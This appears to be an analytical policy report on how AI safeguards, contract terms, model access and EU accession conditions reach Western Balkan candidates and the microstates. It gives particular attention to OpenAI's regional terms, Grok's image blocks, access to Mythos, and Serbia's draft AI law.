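Even the EU can be left out when a company releases a model to only a few customers, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that European authorities had almost no visibility into the model, while the UK was already testing it. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it has an institute that can test such models.

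### What users get in their contracts

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to users of its consumer services who live in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland or the UK. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to all other users of those services, including people in Moldova and all six Western Balkan countries.

| | Consumer in Croatia | Consumer in Montenegro |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with | OpenAI Ireland Ltd | OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a Delaware company |
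| Governing law | Croatian | Californian |
| Disputes | Local courts | Binding arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days; small claims are exempt |
| Group claims | No ban in the terms | Class actions banned |
| OpenAI's liability | Covers losses caused by its breach of the terms, and reasonably foreseeable losses | At most $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is higher, as far as the law allows |
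| Refunds | On request within 14 days of purchase | Only where the law requires them |
| Suspending an account | OpenAI must act "reasonably and objectively" | OpenAI decides; the user can appeal to its support team |
| Training on the user's chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out |

The opt-out from training is the main protection that both groups share. It costs OpenAI little, which fits Davis and Marotta-Wurgler's finding that firms are more likely to extend cheap protections. Only the European group gets the terms that expose OpenAI to lawsuits and refunds.

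Data rights also depend on where the user lives. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists statutory rights to see, correct, delete and transfer personal data, and to complain to the local data protection authority. It also requires consent for personalised advertising. Users of the free version and the cheaper Go subscription who refuse consent can choose between generic ads and a version with no ads but tighter limits. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for the rest of the world. A user in Serbia has many of the same data rights under Serbian law, but the company responsible for her data is in San Francisco, and the Irish regulator has no particular reason to take up her complaint.

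OpenAI moved its EEA and Swiss users to its Irish company in February 2024, after several data protection disputes, including a temporary ban on ChatGPT in Italy. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* describes the move as an attempt to reduce friction with EU regulators. OpenAI never gave its users in the Balkans an Irish contract, whereas most of Facebook's non-European users had one until Facebook moved them off it in 2018.

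UK residents get the European terms even though their contract is with OpenAI's American company, so those terms don't depend on a contract with an Irish company. OpenAI could offer the same terms in Montenegro by changing a list of countries, but it would then have to accept Montenegrin law and courts and a greater risk of paying damages. It had more reason to accept those risks in the UK, which is a large market with strict consumer law.

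Of the five microstates, only Liechtenstein is in the EEA, so its residents get the European terms. People in Andorra, Monaco, San Marino and Vatican City get the same terms as people in Montenegro. Meta, by contrast, includes all five microstates in the European Region for its headsets.

Businesses get less from the European terms than consumers do. If a shop owner in Zagreb uses a consumer account for work, Californian law and the $100 cap apply. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) names the Irish company as the other party for business-service customers in the EEA and Switzerland, and the American company for those everywhere else. A hospital in Podgorica would therefore sign with the American company.

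Other developers make similar distinctions by region. Under an archived version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, consumers in the EEA and Switzerland contract with Anthropic Ireland, and Anthropic wrote separate terms for the UK. Google's general terms, which also cover its Gemini chatbot, name Google Ireland as the contracting company for the EEA and Switzerland, and the American company Google LLC for most other countries, including the UK.

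Meta's treatment of training data differed more visibly between the EU and Serbia. Before it began training AI on public posts in the EU in 2025, Meta notified users there and gave them a form to object. In 2024, Serbia's data protection commissioner complained that Meta had not informed users in Serbia.

Few people are likely to know which version of the terms they have accepted. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), who studied the terms for services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, cite earlier research showing that users do not understand such agreements well.

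### Grok's images of real people

In January 2026 the social network X restricted what its chatbot Grok could do with pictures of real people, after users had made sexualised images of women and children. In an announcement quoted by DW, X said it had stopped all users from editing photos with Grok to show real people in revealing clothing. It also blocked Grok from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

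Some news reports merged Grok's two image blocks. Kurtenbach's (2026) report for the Associated Press, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, describes the block on editing images as limited by local law. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the block on altering images as worldwide and the block on generating them as dependent on local law. X's own wording supports this second reading.

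In a country without such a law, people could no longer use Grok to undress someone in an existing photo, but they could still ask it for a new image of that person in underwear. Serbia may have been one of these countries, since SEE Check found no provision on deepfake pornography in Serbian law. X named no countries and left itself to decide what each country's law forbids. The worldwide measure also had gaps at first, as The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter images the day after the announcement.

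A block based on the user's location works poorly against this kind of harm because the victim may be somewhere else. If Croatia bans such images and Serbia does not, a man in Belgrade can still make one of a woman in Zagreb. The ban gives a woman in Serbia some protection from users in Croatia, but none from users in her own country.

Even so, the case is more encouraging for small states than the cost model was. X has already built the block, so extending it to another country should cost very little. Montenegro might get the block by passing a clear, specific law, without having to threaten X with the loss of a large market. It could copy the AI Act's new ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images, though X would still have to respect the law.

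### Features that arrive earlier outside the EU

Users outside the EU sometimes get new products sooner. In April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that could draw on all of a user's past conversations, but delayed it in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI said it needed extra reviews there to comply with local rules. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on websites for the user, but not at first in the EEA or Switzerland.

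Neither exclusion covered the Western Balkans, Andorra or Monaco, so paying users in Belgrade could have both features before users in Zagreb. Users in Liechtenstein had to wait. OpenAI thus launches some features late in largely the same countries where it offers stronger contractual rights.

It is hard to say whether people in Belgrade were better off. A freelance translator there could start using a helpful tool earlier than a competitor in Zagreb. But a system that remembers everything a person has told it, or acts on websites in their name, creates privacy and security risks, and Serbian users took these on before the European reviews had finished. If a review leads a company to fix a problem for everyone, later users in Serbia benefit too, but early users will already have used the system with the problem in it.

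### Who gets access to Claude Mythos

Mythos Preview raised a different problem for small states, which could be less safe without access to it. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and the people who have to repair those flaws. Anthropic therefore gave the model to roughly 50 selected organisations through Project Glasswing. In June, the company announced that it was adding about 150 more, based in more than 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

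Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a TechCrunch report that names 14 of the countries, citing the *Financial Times*. The list includes Switzerland but none of the Western Balkan six or the microstates. At least two countries are unnamed, and a small state could be among them.

Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on an electricity company that serves only the Western Balkans would affect far fewer. These criteria explain the list of countries better than political ties or population do. The report describes the listed countries as friendly to the United States, but Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia are in NATO and aren't on the list. New Zealand is on it, although it has fewer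 people than Serbia.

Such a company can still benefit from the programme. Anthropic reported that its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. When a software maker repairs one, customers in Montenegro can install the same update as customers in Germany. But the benefit depends on how quickly they install it, because attackers can study a published update to work out what it repaired and then exploit the flaw in organisations that have not yet applied it, which makes a ministry with two or three IT specialists an easy target.

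Access was also easy to lose. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the newer Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer in response. It disagreed with the order, arguing that the jailbreak that prompted it was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws.

The order treated Croatia and Montenegro alike. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the older preview model, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off. Two weeks after the order, Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) reported the first easing of the order. ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by September, after Brussels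 negotiated, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

The EU needed about three months to get access for its own agency, so North Macedonia's government would probably struggle to get it alone. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programmes, which may give a Macedonian bank or security team a better chance. But the US government could interrupt that access again, and North Macedonia would have no say in the decision.

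### Safeguards by reach

Companies seem most likely to apply a safeguard worldwide when leaving it out in one country would endanger people in others. They have less reason to extend a safeguard that mainly protects the local user, unless it costs them almost nothing. The risk to people in other countries is a better explanation for why filters against misuse apply worldwide than the cost of running two versions.

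| Safeguard | Where it applies | Main limit for a small state |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training and fixes made after testing | Wherever the company offers the same model | May work less well in small languages |
| Security of the weights | Worldwide | Does not help once a company publishes the weights |
| Cyberattack material left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Every copy | Users can retrain the model, which remains a capable hacker |
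| Fable 5's safeguards against misuse | Apparently worldwide | Approved organisations can get a model without some of them |
| Published safety frameworks | Generally all countries where the model is used | Local authorities cannot enforce them |
| OpenAI's opt-out from training | Worldwide | Outside Europe, harder to enforce |
| OpenAI's local courts, 14-day refunds and wider liability | EEA, Switzerland and the UK | Excludes the Western Balkans and four of the five microstates |
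| Grok's block on undressing people in photos | Worldwide, according to X | Did not fully work at first |
| Grok's block on generating such images | Countries where they are illegal | Requires a national law that X recognises |
| Use of Mythos to find software flaws | Selected or approved organisations | Most others must wait for the software updates |

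## How does the EU accession process make a candidate adopt AI rules?

The EU ties membership and money to stated reforms, a practice known as accession conditionality. This has led Western Balkan countries to pass much of their GDPR-style legislation. It is now starting to produce AI laws too, though later than the EU planned. These laws can do little about frontier models until the country that passes them joins the EU.

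### From association agreement to membership

The legal starting point for each of the Western Balkan six is a Stabilisation and Association Agreement, a treaty with the EU that frees trade and commits the country to bring its laws gradually into line with EU law. North Macedonia's has been in force since 2004 and Kosovo's, the newest, since 2016. Moldova has a similar association agreement. All of these agreements predate the AI Act, but the commitment covers EU law as it develops. The agreements set no deadline for an AI law, however, and the EU can't fine a country for being slow.

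Firmer conditions come with the membership negotiations. The EU divides its law into 35 chapters and has grouped 33 of them into six clusters. AI falls mainly under chapter 10, on digital transformation and media, which belongs to cluster 3. Some parts of the AI Act also concern other chapters, such as product safety (chapter 1), copyright (chapter 7) and fundamental rights (chapter 23). The negotiations go through these stages:

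1. The Commission compares the country's laws with EU law, which officials call screening.
2. The member states can set opening benchmarks, which the country must meet before talks on a cluster begin.
3. When talks begin, the member states set closing benchmarks for each chapter. These usually require the country to pass certain laws and show that its authorities can enforce them.
4. Once the country meets the closing benchmarks, the member states provisionally close the chapter. They can still return to it if the country backslides or EU law changes.
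5. After all the chapters are closed, the two sides sign an accession treaty, which the country and every member state must ratify.

The member states must agree unanimously to open or close any part of the negotiations, so a country can meet the conditions and still wait. The European Commission's *Serbia 2025 Report* (2025) found that Serbia met the opening benchmarks for cluster 3, but the member states had not agreed to open it. Serbia had opened 22 of the 35 chapters, not including chapter 10, and provisionally closed two.

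### What the EU asks for on AI

Each year the Commission gives every country two marks per chapter. One describes how well prepared the country is, on a five-step scale from "early stage" to "well advanced", and the other describes its progress over the past year (European Western Balkans, *Montenegro and Albania make strong progress, while others stagnate*, 2026). The Commission then adds recommendations.

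In 2025 the European Commission rated Serbia "moderately prepared" in chapter 10 and asked it to "further align" its digital legislation with EU law. According to *2025 enlargement package in Brussels*, an article on the Serbian news site Mondo, the request named four EU laws: the Gigabit Infrastructure Act (on building fast networks), eIDAS 2.0 (on digital identity), the NIS2 Directive (on cybersecurity) and the AI Act. The request did not distinguish between the parts of the AI Act that Serbia could usefully adopt now and those that only work inside the EU. The rating also covers more than AI, so a country could improve it by passing a good telecoms law and doing nothing about AI.

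The EU provisionally closed chapter 10 with Montenegro in December 2024, four months after the AI Act entered into force, although Montenegro had no AI law. The EU had opened the chapter and set its closing benchmarks in 2014, seven years before the Commission proposed the Act. By closing the chapter, the EU gave up its most obvious opportunity to insist that Montenegro prepare to apply the Act. Montenegro must still be able to apply it on the day it joins, and the Commission can keep asking about it in the yearly reports.

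### A law that cannot apply yet

The negotiating chapters date from a time when most EU law consisted of directives, which a candidate could write into national law before joining and then show to the Commission. The AI Act is a regulation that binds a country only once it joins, so a candidate must prepare to apply it from the first day of membership.

*Transposing the EU Digital Acquis* (Krivokapić and Muftić, 2026), a paper from the SHARE Foundation network, points out that the EU has published no official guidance on how candidates should adopt its digital laws.

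A candidate that copies the whole AI Act into national law faces two problems. First, the copy goes out of date whenever the EU amends the original. A copy made in 2025 would have had the wrong dates for high-risk systems by July 2026. Second, the country would have to repeal most of the copy on the day it joined the EU, because EU law generally doesn't allow a member state to restate a regulation as if it were national law.

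Krivokapić and Muftić's alternative depends on who enforces the law in question and how soon the country is likely to join. They sort the EU's digital regulations into three types:

| Who enforces it in the EU | Examples | If membership is near | If membership is distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authorities | GDPR | Adopt the substance in full | Adopt the substance in full |
| National authorities and the Commission | DSA, AI Act | Prepare stand-by acts and build the institutions | Identify gaps and build institutions, then adopt temporary or partial laws |
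| Almost entirely the Commission | Digital Markets Act (competition rules for the largest platforms) | Do the minimum | Adjust existing sectoral laws where useful |

A stand-by act is a law that parliament passes now but that takes effect on the day of accession. For the AI Act, it would name the authorities that will supervise AI systems in the country, give them powers and set national fines. Parliament would also repeal any rules that conflict with the AI Act. Krivokapić and Muftić recommend this for Montenegro and Albania, which can use the time before accession to hire and train staff.

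Krivokapić and Muftić expect Serbia, North Macedonia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Kosovo to wait five to ten years or more for accession, so stand-by acts alone could leave people there without any rules for a decade. These countries could adopt the parts of the AI Act that are useful at home, such as duties for banks that use AI to assess loans, in a temporary law that the Act would later replace. Moldova and Ukraine are in between, because their politics favour fast accession but their institutions are stretched. Krivokapić and Muftić suggest that these two start with the most urgent risks, especially disinformation.

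This advice seems sensible, though no country has yet tested it on the AI Act. The danger is that a government uses "temporary" and "partial" as excuses to leave out rules that restrain it. Krivokapić and Muftić recognize this danger and say that flexibility must not weaken core rights or produce laws that are not enforced. They also want someone to monitor what candidates adopt.

### What this means for frontier models

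Krivokapić and Muftić warn candidates not to duplicate the Commission's powers, such as its supervision of general-purpose model providers. The Commission supervises these providers wherever they are based, so Croatia's authorities don't evaluate OpenAI's models, and Montenegro's won't either once it joins the EU.

A candidate that follows this advice therefore adopts almost nothing on frontier models. Its stand-by act doesn't need to restate the duties to test models, reduce systemic risks or report incidents, because those duties will apply automatically when it joins. However well Montenegro prepares, it will become part of "the Union market" only on the day it joins. The Commission's powers over OpenAI and Google will then cover what they sell there, people in Herceg Novi will count as "affected persons" in the Union, and Montenegro's authorities will be able to send the AI Office a reasoned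 request.

Serbia's parliament could ignore the advice and require American developers to send their safety documentation to a regulator in Belgrade. But the regulator would need specialists who can judge a model evaluation, and few people in the world can. Companies could also ignore the requirement, as most technology giants at first ignored Serbia's rule on local representatives. Serbia could instead require only a copy of any incident report that concerns it. Developers could comply with little effort, though Serbia would still have no strong means of enforcing the law.

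Candidates therefore benefit mostly from preparing for other parts of the Act. An authority that can check a hospital's diagnostic software or a police force's use of facial recognition is useful both before and after accession. It would also be the obvious body to collect evidence about a chatbot and send it to Brussels later. Krivokapić and Muftić propose separate agreements with the EU to bring the Western Balkans into its digital governance before they join.

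### The Growth Plan pays by reform step

Membership is a distant reward, so the EU also offers funding for reforms along the way. Its Growth Plan for the Western Balkans includes the Reform and Growth Facility, a fund of €6 billion in grants and low-interest loans for 2024 to 2027. Each government agrees a Reform Agenda with the Commission. The agenda divides reforms into steps, each with a deadline and a set payment. Twice a year, the government can request payment for the steps it has completed.

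Some conditions apply to the whole fund. A government must respect democratic institutions and human rights, and Serbia and Kosovo must engage in normalising their relations. The Commission can therefore withhold money from a government that has completed its digital reforms but undermined its courts.

Under the fund's founding regulation (Council of the EU, 2024), the Commission withholds the money for any step it finds a country has not completed. The country normally has 12 months from that finding to complete the step, or 24 months in the fund's first year. If it misses that deadline, the Commission cuts its allocation by the amount withheld. The Commission pays nothing for steps still incomplete on 31 December 2028 and may give the money to other countries in the region.

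### Serbia's late AI law

One step in Serbia's Reform Agenda was to adopt a law on artificial intelligence by December 2025, "based on a high-risk approach" and with "the necessary enforcement structures in place". The step is worth €13,587,623.37, according to the *First Independent Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Reform Agenda* (2026). The report is by the National Convention on the European Union (NCEU), the platform through which Serbian civil society takes part in the accession process.

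The wording points to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and doesn't mention general-purpose models. Serbia could probably earn the full amount with a law that has no provision on frontier models. Such a law would also be consistent with Krivokapić and Muftić's advice.

The sum is probably too small to be a strong incentive. It is less than 1 per cent of the €1.586 billion that Serbia can receive from the fund, and half what Serbia could receive for aligning its visa policy with the EU's for at least three countries. Most of the money is also a loan. If the Commission split the payment for the AI law as it split Serbia's first payment in January 2026, about €4 million would be grants and €10 million loans. Around €6 million, all of it borrowed, would reach the treasury, and the rest would go to infrastructure projects.

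Serbia missed its December 2025 deadline for the law. NCEU reports that the ministry responsible for science set up a working group in 2024, which grew to 45 members. Only two represented civil society, one of them SHARE Foundation. The group stopped work after parliament elected a new government in April 2025. The ministry announced a fresh start on 1 December 2025, but nobody had published a draft by the time NCEU finished its report in spring 2026.

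Vreme, a Belgrade weekly, reported on 6 October 2026 that Serbia had to pass its AI law by the end of the year to receive the Growth Plan money. A state secretary had promised in August that it would. But according to Vreme's *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri*, the law was still a "working version", not an official draft, and critics said it lacked independent supervision.

The end-of-year date fits a 12-month extension from the step's original deadline. Read literally, the regulation starts the 12 months later, when the Commission first finds the step incomplete. But the Commission seems to count from the due date. In January 2026 it assessed Serbia's steps due in December 2024, and gave Serbia until 31 December 2026 to complete the ones it had missed. If it treats the AI law the same way, Serbia has less than a month left.

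Politics makes it harder for Serbia to adopt AI rules. According to headlines that accompany The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026), the Student List, which grew out of the student protest movement, won Serbia's election in October 2026, and its future government may hold a referendum on joining the EU. The last change of government halted work on the AI law for most of a year.

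Rushing the law through might not earn the money either. Serbia passed a cybersecurity law in October 2025, but NCEU judged that step incomplete because, among other gaps, the penalties did not match EU law. The Commission may be more lenient than NCEU, but the AI step requires enforcement structures as well as a law, and Serbia would have a weak case for payment if its enforcement authority existed only on paper.

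The AI law is one of many overdue reforms in Serbia. Of the 37 steps due by the end of 2025, the Commission had approved three by January 2026, and NCEU judged that Serbia had completed only six of the other 34. NCEU also concluded that Serbia no longer met the fund's condition on democracy and human rights. Agence Europe's *European Commission urges Belgrade to make progress on Rule of law* reported that in May the Commission said it had not decided to suspend Serbia's funding, contradicting what its enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, had implied. A suspension would affect far more than €13.6 million, and passing an AI law would do little to prevent it.

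### The timetable after November 2026

The Commission published its latest yearly reports, the Enlargement Package, on 4 November 2026. It proposed one-year roadmaps for Montenegro, Albania, Moldova and Ukraine, according to The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026). European Western Balkans calculated the scores in the table by converting the Commission's preparation marks into an average from 1 to 5.

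| Country | Position in November 2026 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Montenegro | At least 23 of 33 chapters provisionally closed | 3.98 |
| Albania | All clusters open; could soon close four chapters | 3.31 |
| Moldova | Four clusters open; conditions met for the rest | Not scored |
| Serbia | No substantive progress in the talks | 3.13 |
| North Macedonia | Has not adopted the constitutional amendments it promised | 3.13 |
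| Kosovo | Reforms stalled during an institutional crisis, which has since eased | 2.11 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | "Increasingly disengaging" from its EU path | 1.67 |

Montenegro had closed 21 chapters when the package came out. It closed two more on 6 November, on free movement of goods and on food safety, according to the European Commission's *Enlargement* (2026) notice. The chapter on free movement of goods covers much of the product-safety law that the AI Act's high-risk rules rely on. At most ten chapters then remained, and Montenegro wants to close them all by the end of 2026. The New Union Post's *The month of truth for historic 2026 of EU accession is here* (2026) described December as decisive for Montenegro, Albania, Moldova and Ukraine.

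The EU and Montenegro have already begun work on Montenegro's accession treaty. In May, Kos said the technical talks could finish at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and that membership by 2028 was possible if Montenegro kept making progress, according to CeSPI's *Montenegro, Working group on the Accession Treaty established* (2026). By 2028, most of the AI Act's duties will be in force, including those for high-risk systems in listed uses. Companies and authorities in member states such as Croatia will have had to comply with these duties in stages since 2025, while those in Montenegro would have to comply with nearly all of them from the day it joins, unless the treaty gives them extra time.

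EU governments have also begun to discuss safeguard clauses for new accession treaties, with Montenegro in mind. In earlier treaties, such clauses let the EU take measures against a new member that failed to meet its commitments. The new clauses might keep some pressure on Montenegro to staff its AI authority after it joins.

The other countries will wait longer. Albania aims to finish its negotiations by the end of 2027. In its 2025 package, the Commission called early 2028 an "ambitious but achievable" goal for Moldova to do the same, according to Eunews, an Italian news site. Both would join later still, because every member state has to ratify the treaty. Serbia, North Macedonia, Bosnia and Kosovo have no date reliable enough to plan around.

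### Why conditionality has worked less well in the Balkans

Eight countries from Central Europe and the Baltic joined the EU in 2004, four to six years after they began negotiating. Montenegro began in 2012 and Serbia in 2014, and neither has joined. In *Governance by Conditionality*, a 2004 article, the political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier explained why the earlier candidates adopted so much EU law. They argued that a government complies when the EU's conditions are clear, the reward is large and reasonably near, the EU's promise to grant the reward and its threat to withhold it are both believable, and compliance doesn't harm those in power too much at home.

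The promise of membership has been harder to believe in the Balkans. North Macedonia became a candidate in 2005 and changed its name in 2019 to end a dispute with Greece. France and then Bulgaria blocked the start of its accession talks, and North Macedonia now has to amend its constitution as well. A Macedonian minister could reasonably doubt that an AI law would bring membership closer. The promise is much more credible in Montenegro, which has moved faster.

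AI law looks easier to adopt than other reforms in that it threatens those in power less. Independent prosecutors can put ministers in prison, whereas a duty to document hiring software threatens hardly anyone. Encouragingly, Serbia and North Macedonia kept aligning with EU rules on traded goods while their accession stalled. NCEU likewise found that the steps Serbia completed were mostly technical. But parts of the AI Act restrain governments, such as the limits on facial recognition by police and the requirement for supervisors who can act independently. A reluctant government would probably weaken those parts first.

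In *Money, Power, Glory*, a 2020 article, Solveig Richter and Natasha Wunsch found that Western Balkan governments increasingly complied with EU demands on paper while democracy stagnated or declined. They argued that the accession process had unintentionally helped entrenched leaders, partly by bringing them money and international prestige, and partly by giving governments the leading role at the expense of parliaments and civil society. The drafting of Serbia's AI law fits their point about the leading role of governments. A payment deadline also gives a government a reason to shorten public debate, and NCEU found that debate had been shortened for several other reforms.

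Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's condition about clarity is especially hard to meet for AI. The Central European candidates mostly had to adopt directives and could see what full adoption required. Nobody has told today's candidates which parts of the AI Act to adopt before they join, and the EU changed its own timetable in July 2026. Even among existing members, many missed the Act's August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities.

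Weak administration is probably the largest obstacle. Serbia's AI law stalled because a working group stopped meeting, and there is little sign that anyone powerful opposed the law. Montenegro and Albania will have to hire AI specialists for their new authorities in small labour markets where private firms already outbid the state.

These obstacles matter less for frontier models than for the rest of the Act, because the Commission supervises those models. Once Montenegro was a member, OpenAI would have the same duties even if the authority in Podgorica were badly staffed. Users there would get that protection when Montenegro joined, and the date of accession depends far more on courts, corruption, foreign policy and 27 national governments than on anything a candidate does about AI.

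## What AI laws have the candidate countries written?

In July 2026 none of the Western Balkan six had a law on artificial intelligence, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale pa kontroll në Ballkanin Perëndimor* ("Artificial intelligence without control in the Western Balkans"), a Radio Free Europe report by Bogdanović, Zogu and Zvijerac. Most of the state institutions they asked had no clear rule on whether officials could use tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini at work.

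The reprint in KOHA (2026), an Albanian-language newspaper in North Macedonia, reports that some institutions admitted staff used these tools to draft and translate documents or to analyse large amounts of data, while others denied any use. Most kept no records, so the denials are hard to check. Some had no technical barrier to stop employees from pasting official documents or citizens' personal data into a chatbot. The institutions said the employee would be responsible if that went wrong, but punishing an official in Sarajevo would not recover data already sent to a company in California.

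Serbia and Albania had draft laws by then. Albania's public consultation on its draft ended in June 2026, and Serbia's draft was still a working version in October.

### Serbia's working draft

The most detailed public account of the Serbian draft is *Zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji*, by NALED, an alliance of businesses, municipalities and non-profits that belongs to the group drafting the law. It summarises the draft as it stood after the group's first meeting, so details may have changed. Irena Đorđević Šušić, who heads NALED's innovation unit, described the draft in June as essentially a copy of the EU's act, according to Dan's *Srbija bi do kraja godine mogla dobiti prvi zakon o AI* (2026). Her description is largely true of the risk classes and the bans, but less so of the rules on models, testing and fines.

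| Subject | EU AI Act | Serbia's working draft, as NALED summarises it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Banned, high-risk, transparency duties, minimal risk | The same four |
| Bans | The original eight, plus the 2026 ban on systems that make sexual images without consent | The original eight |
| High-risk uses | Eight listed areas, plus regulated products such as medical devices | Ten areas, with healthcare and elections listed separately |
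| Check before sale | Usually by the provider itself | By the maker for some classes; by an outside body, as a rule, for the most sensitive |
| General-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Much the same, plus registration before the model enters the market |
| Models with systemic risk | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | A separate category, but no extra duties listed |
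| How long makers keep a high-risk system's logs | At least six months | At least ten years |
| Highest fine for a banned system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 2 million dinars (about €17,000) |
| Military use | Exempt | Exempt |

The ban is missing because NALED's summary describes the draft as it was in June, and the EU adopted its ban in July. Serbia could still add it, and it might be the most useful single addition for people there. A clear ban might be enough to get X to turn on Grok's country-by-country image block in Serbia.

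The draft's eight bans follow the Act closely, including its conditions for live facial recognition. Police could use it in public places only in exceptional cases, with a court order that limits the time and area. In an emergency they could start without a court order if they asked for approval within 24 hours, as under the Act. How well this safeguard works depends on whether judges refuse weak requests, which no draft can guarantee.

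The Serbian draft copies the EU's text on high-risk systems, which would give Serbians protections they don't get from EU law. Training data would have to reflect the geographic and social setting in which a system will be used. NALED gives the example of a system for awarding farm subsidies that turns down small farmers because it was trained only on data from large agricultural companies. The draft would require a provider to consider farmers in Serbia, whereas the AI Act requires it to consider farmers in the EU. Public authorities would also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before introducing it, and enter the assessment in a register.

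The timetable could leave companies too little time to have their systems tested. The new AI agency would have 12 months from the law's entry into force to set up its register and see the first outside testing bodies accredited, and companies would have the same 12 months to make their existing systems comply. A hospital supplier could therefore reach its deadline just as the first laboratory able to test its software opened. The EU postponed its own high-risk rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

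In its AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, Serbia's government planned to have an AI law in force by the end of 2027 (Šokinjov, *Pravni i etički principi regulisanja veštačke inteligencije*). The Growth Plan deadline brought that forward by about a year.

### What the draft would ask of OpenAI

On paper, the Serbian draft would bind foreign developers of frontier models, because it applies to foreign makers of AI systems used in Serbia. NALED gives the example of a chatbot service with no office in the country. A company such as OpenAI would have to name a legal representative in Serbia, register each general-purpose model with the agency before putting it on the Serbian market, keep technical documentation, and publish a detailed summary of the training content.

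The registration duty in Serbia's draft goes further than the AI Act, which requires providers to notify the Commission only about models that reach the systemic-risk threshold. The draft goes less far on safety. It describes models with systemic risk as very large models used worldwide whose failure or misuse could destabilise markets, threaten security or enable mass manipulation. But NALED's summary mentions no computation threshold and no duty to test such models adversarially or reduce their risks.

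AI makers would have to report serious incidents, such as a malfunction that leads to a death, to Serbia's science ministry. This could give Serbia the kind of incident reports that under the AI Act go only to EU authorities. Makers would have two days to report if there was an immediate threat to life or of mass damage, and 15 days otherwise. NALED doesn't limit this duty to high-risk systems, so it might cover a death in Niš that a chatbot contributed to.

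Enforcement is much weaker. NALED lists fines of up to 2 million dinars for banned systems and for false information, and up to 1 million for breaches of the high-risk rules. It lists no fine for a developer that fails to register a model. The maximum fine is the same as in Serbia's data protection law, which had little effect on most technology giants.

The agency could also order a company to withdraw a system, or ban the system permanently. This is a serious threat to a Belgrade firm. Blocking ChatGPT because an American company had not filed a form would cut off Serbian users, and many of them would get round the block, as Albanians did when their government blocked TikTok. The agency could credibly use this power against a dangerous product, but it could hardly do so to enforce a filing requirement.

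Serbia's draft law would probably do more to control how Serbian institutions use AI than how American laboratories build it. Importers would have to check that a foreign system had its certificate, documentation and registration before bringing it in, and hospitals and banks would have duties of their own when they used high-risk systems. Inspectors could enforce these rules more easily against local firms, such as a company in Novi Sad that resells a foreign diagnostic tool, than against foreign developers.

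Registration could even delay access if the agency insisted on examining each model, which is another reason to follow Krivokapić and Muftić's advice not to duplicate the Commission's work. A short notification would be enough.

### An exemption borrowed from the EU

Ana Toskić Cvetinović of Partners Serbia, a non-profit that works on human rights and the rule of law, sees the defence sector as the biggest problem with the draft. She told Vreme that the exemption for defence doesn't suit a country outside the EU.

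The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, largely because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. Croatia's parliament, for example, can write its own rules on military AI. In Serbia, the same parliament legislates on both AI and national security. If it copied the exemption, the country's only AI law would not cover the army, and parliament itself would have to write any rules that did.

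The contrast is weaker in practice than in law, because EU member states can also leave military and intelligence uses of AI unregulated. A general AI law may also be a poor place for rules on weapons, and Serbia's constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights would still bind its army and intelligence services. But the government can't justify the exemption simply by citing the EU's. Toskić Cvetinović also mentioned press reports that a drone factory had opened in Belgrade in cooperation with Israel, which she considers a reason to regulate military technology now.

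NALED describes the exemption as covering "military and security purposes", without the Act's limiting word "exclusively". If the final law also omits that word, the interior ministry could argue that a camera network it bought for public security is exempt from the rules on facial recognition. Albania's draft keeps "exclusively", but it also copies an exemption that the EU wrote for a different division of powers.

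### Who would supervise AI in Serbia?

The government would appoint the director of the new AI agency and approve its budget, so Toskić Cvetinović expects the agency to have no independence. The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially. Independence matters because many of the high-risk systems in Serbia will belong to the state, and the agency would have to be willing to stop a system even if a minister had just announced it.

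The data protection commissioner, whom parliament elects, would also keep a supervisory role, as would the science ministry and two inspectorates. A Council for Artificial Intelligence would advise the government. Toskić Cvetinović objects that the draft leaves out the role the AI Act gives civil society and academics in monitoring how AI is used. NALED doesn't say who would sit on the council, and reserving some seats for these groups would be an easy way to meet part of her objection.

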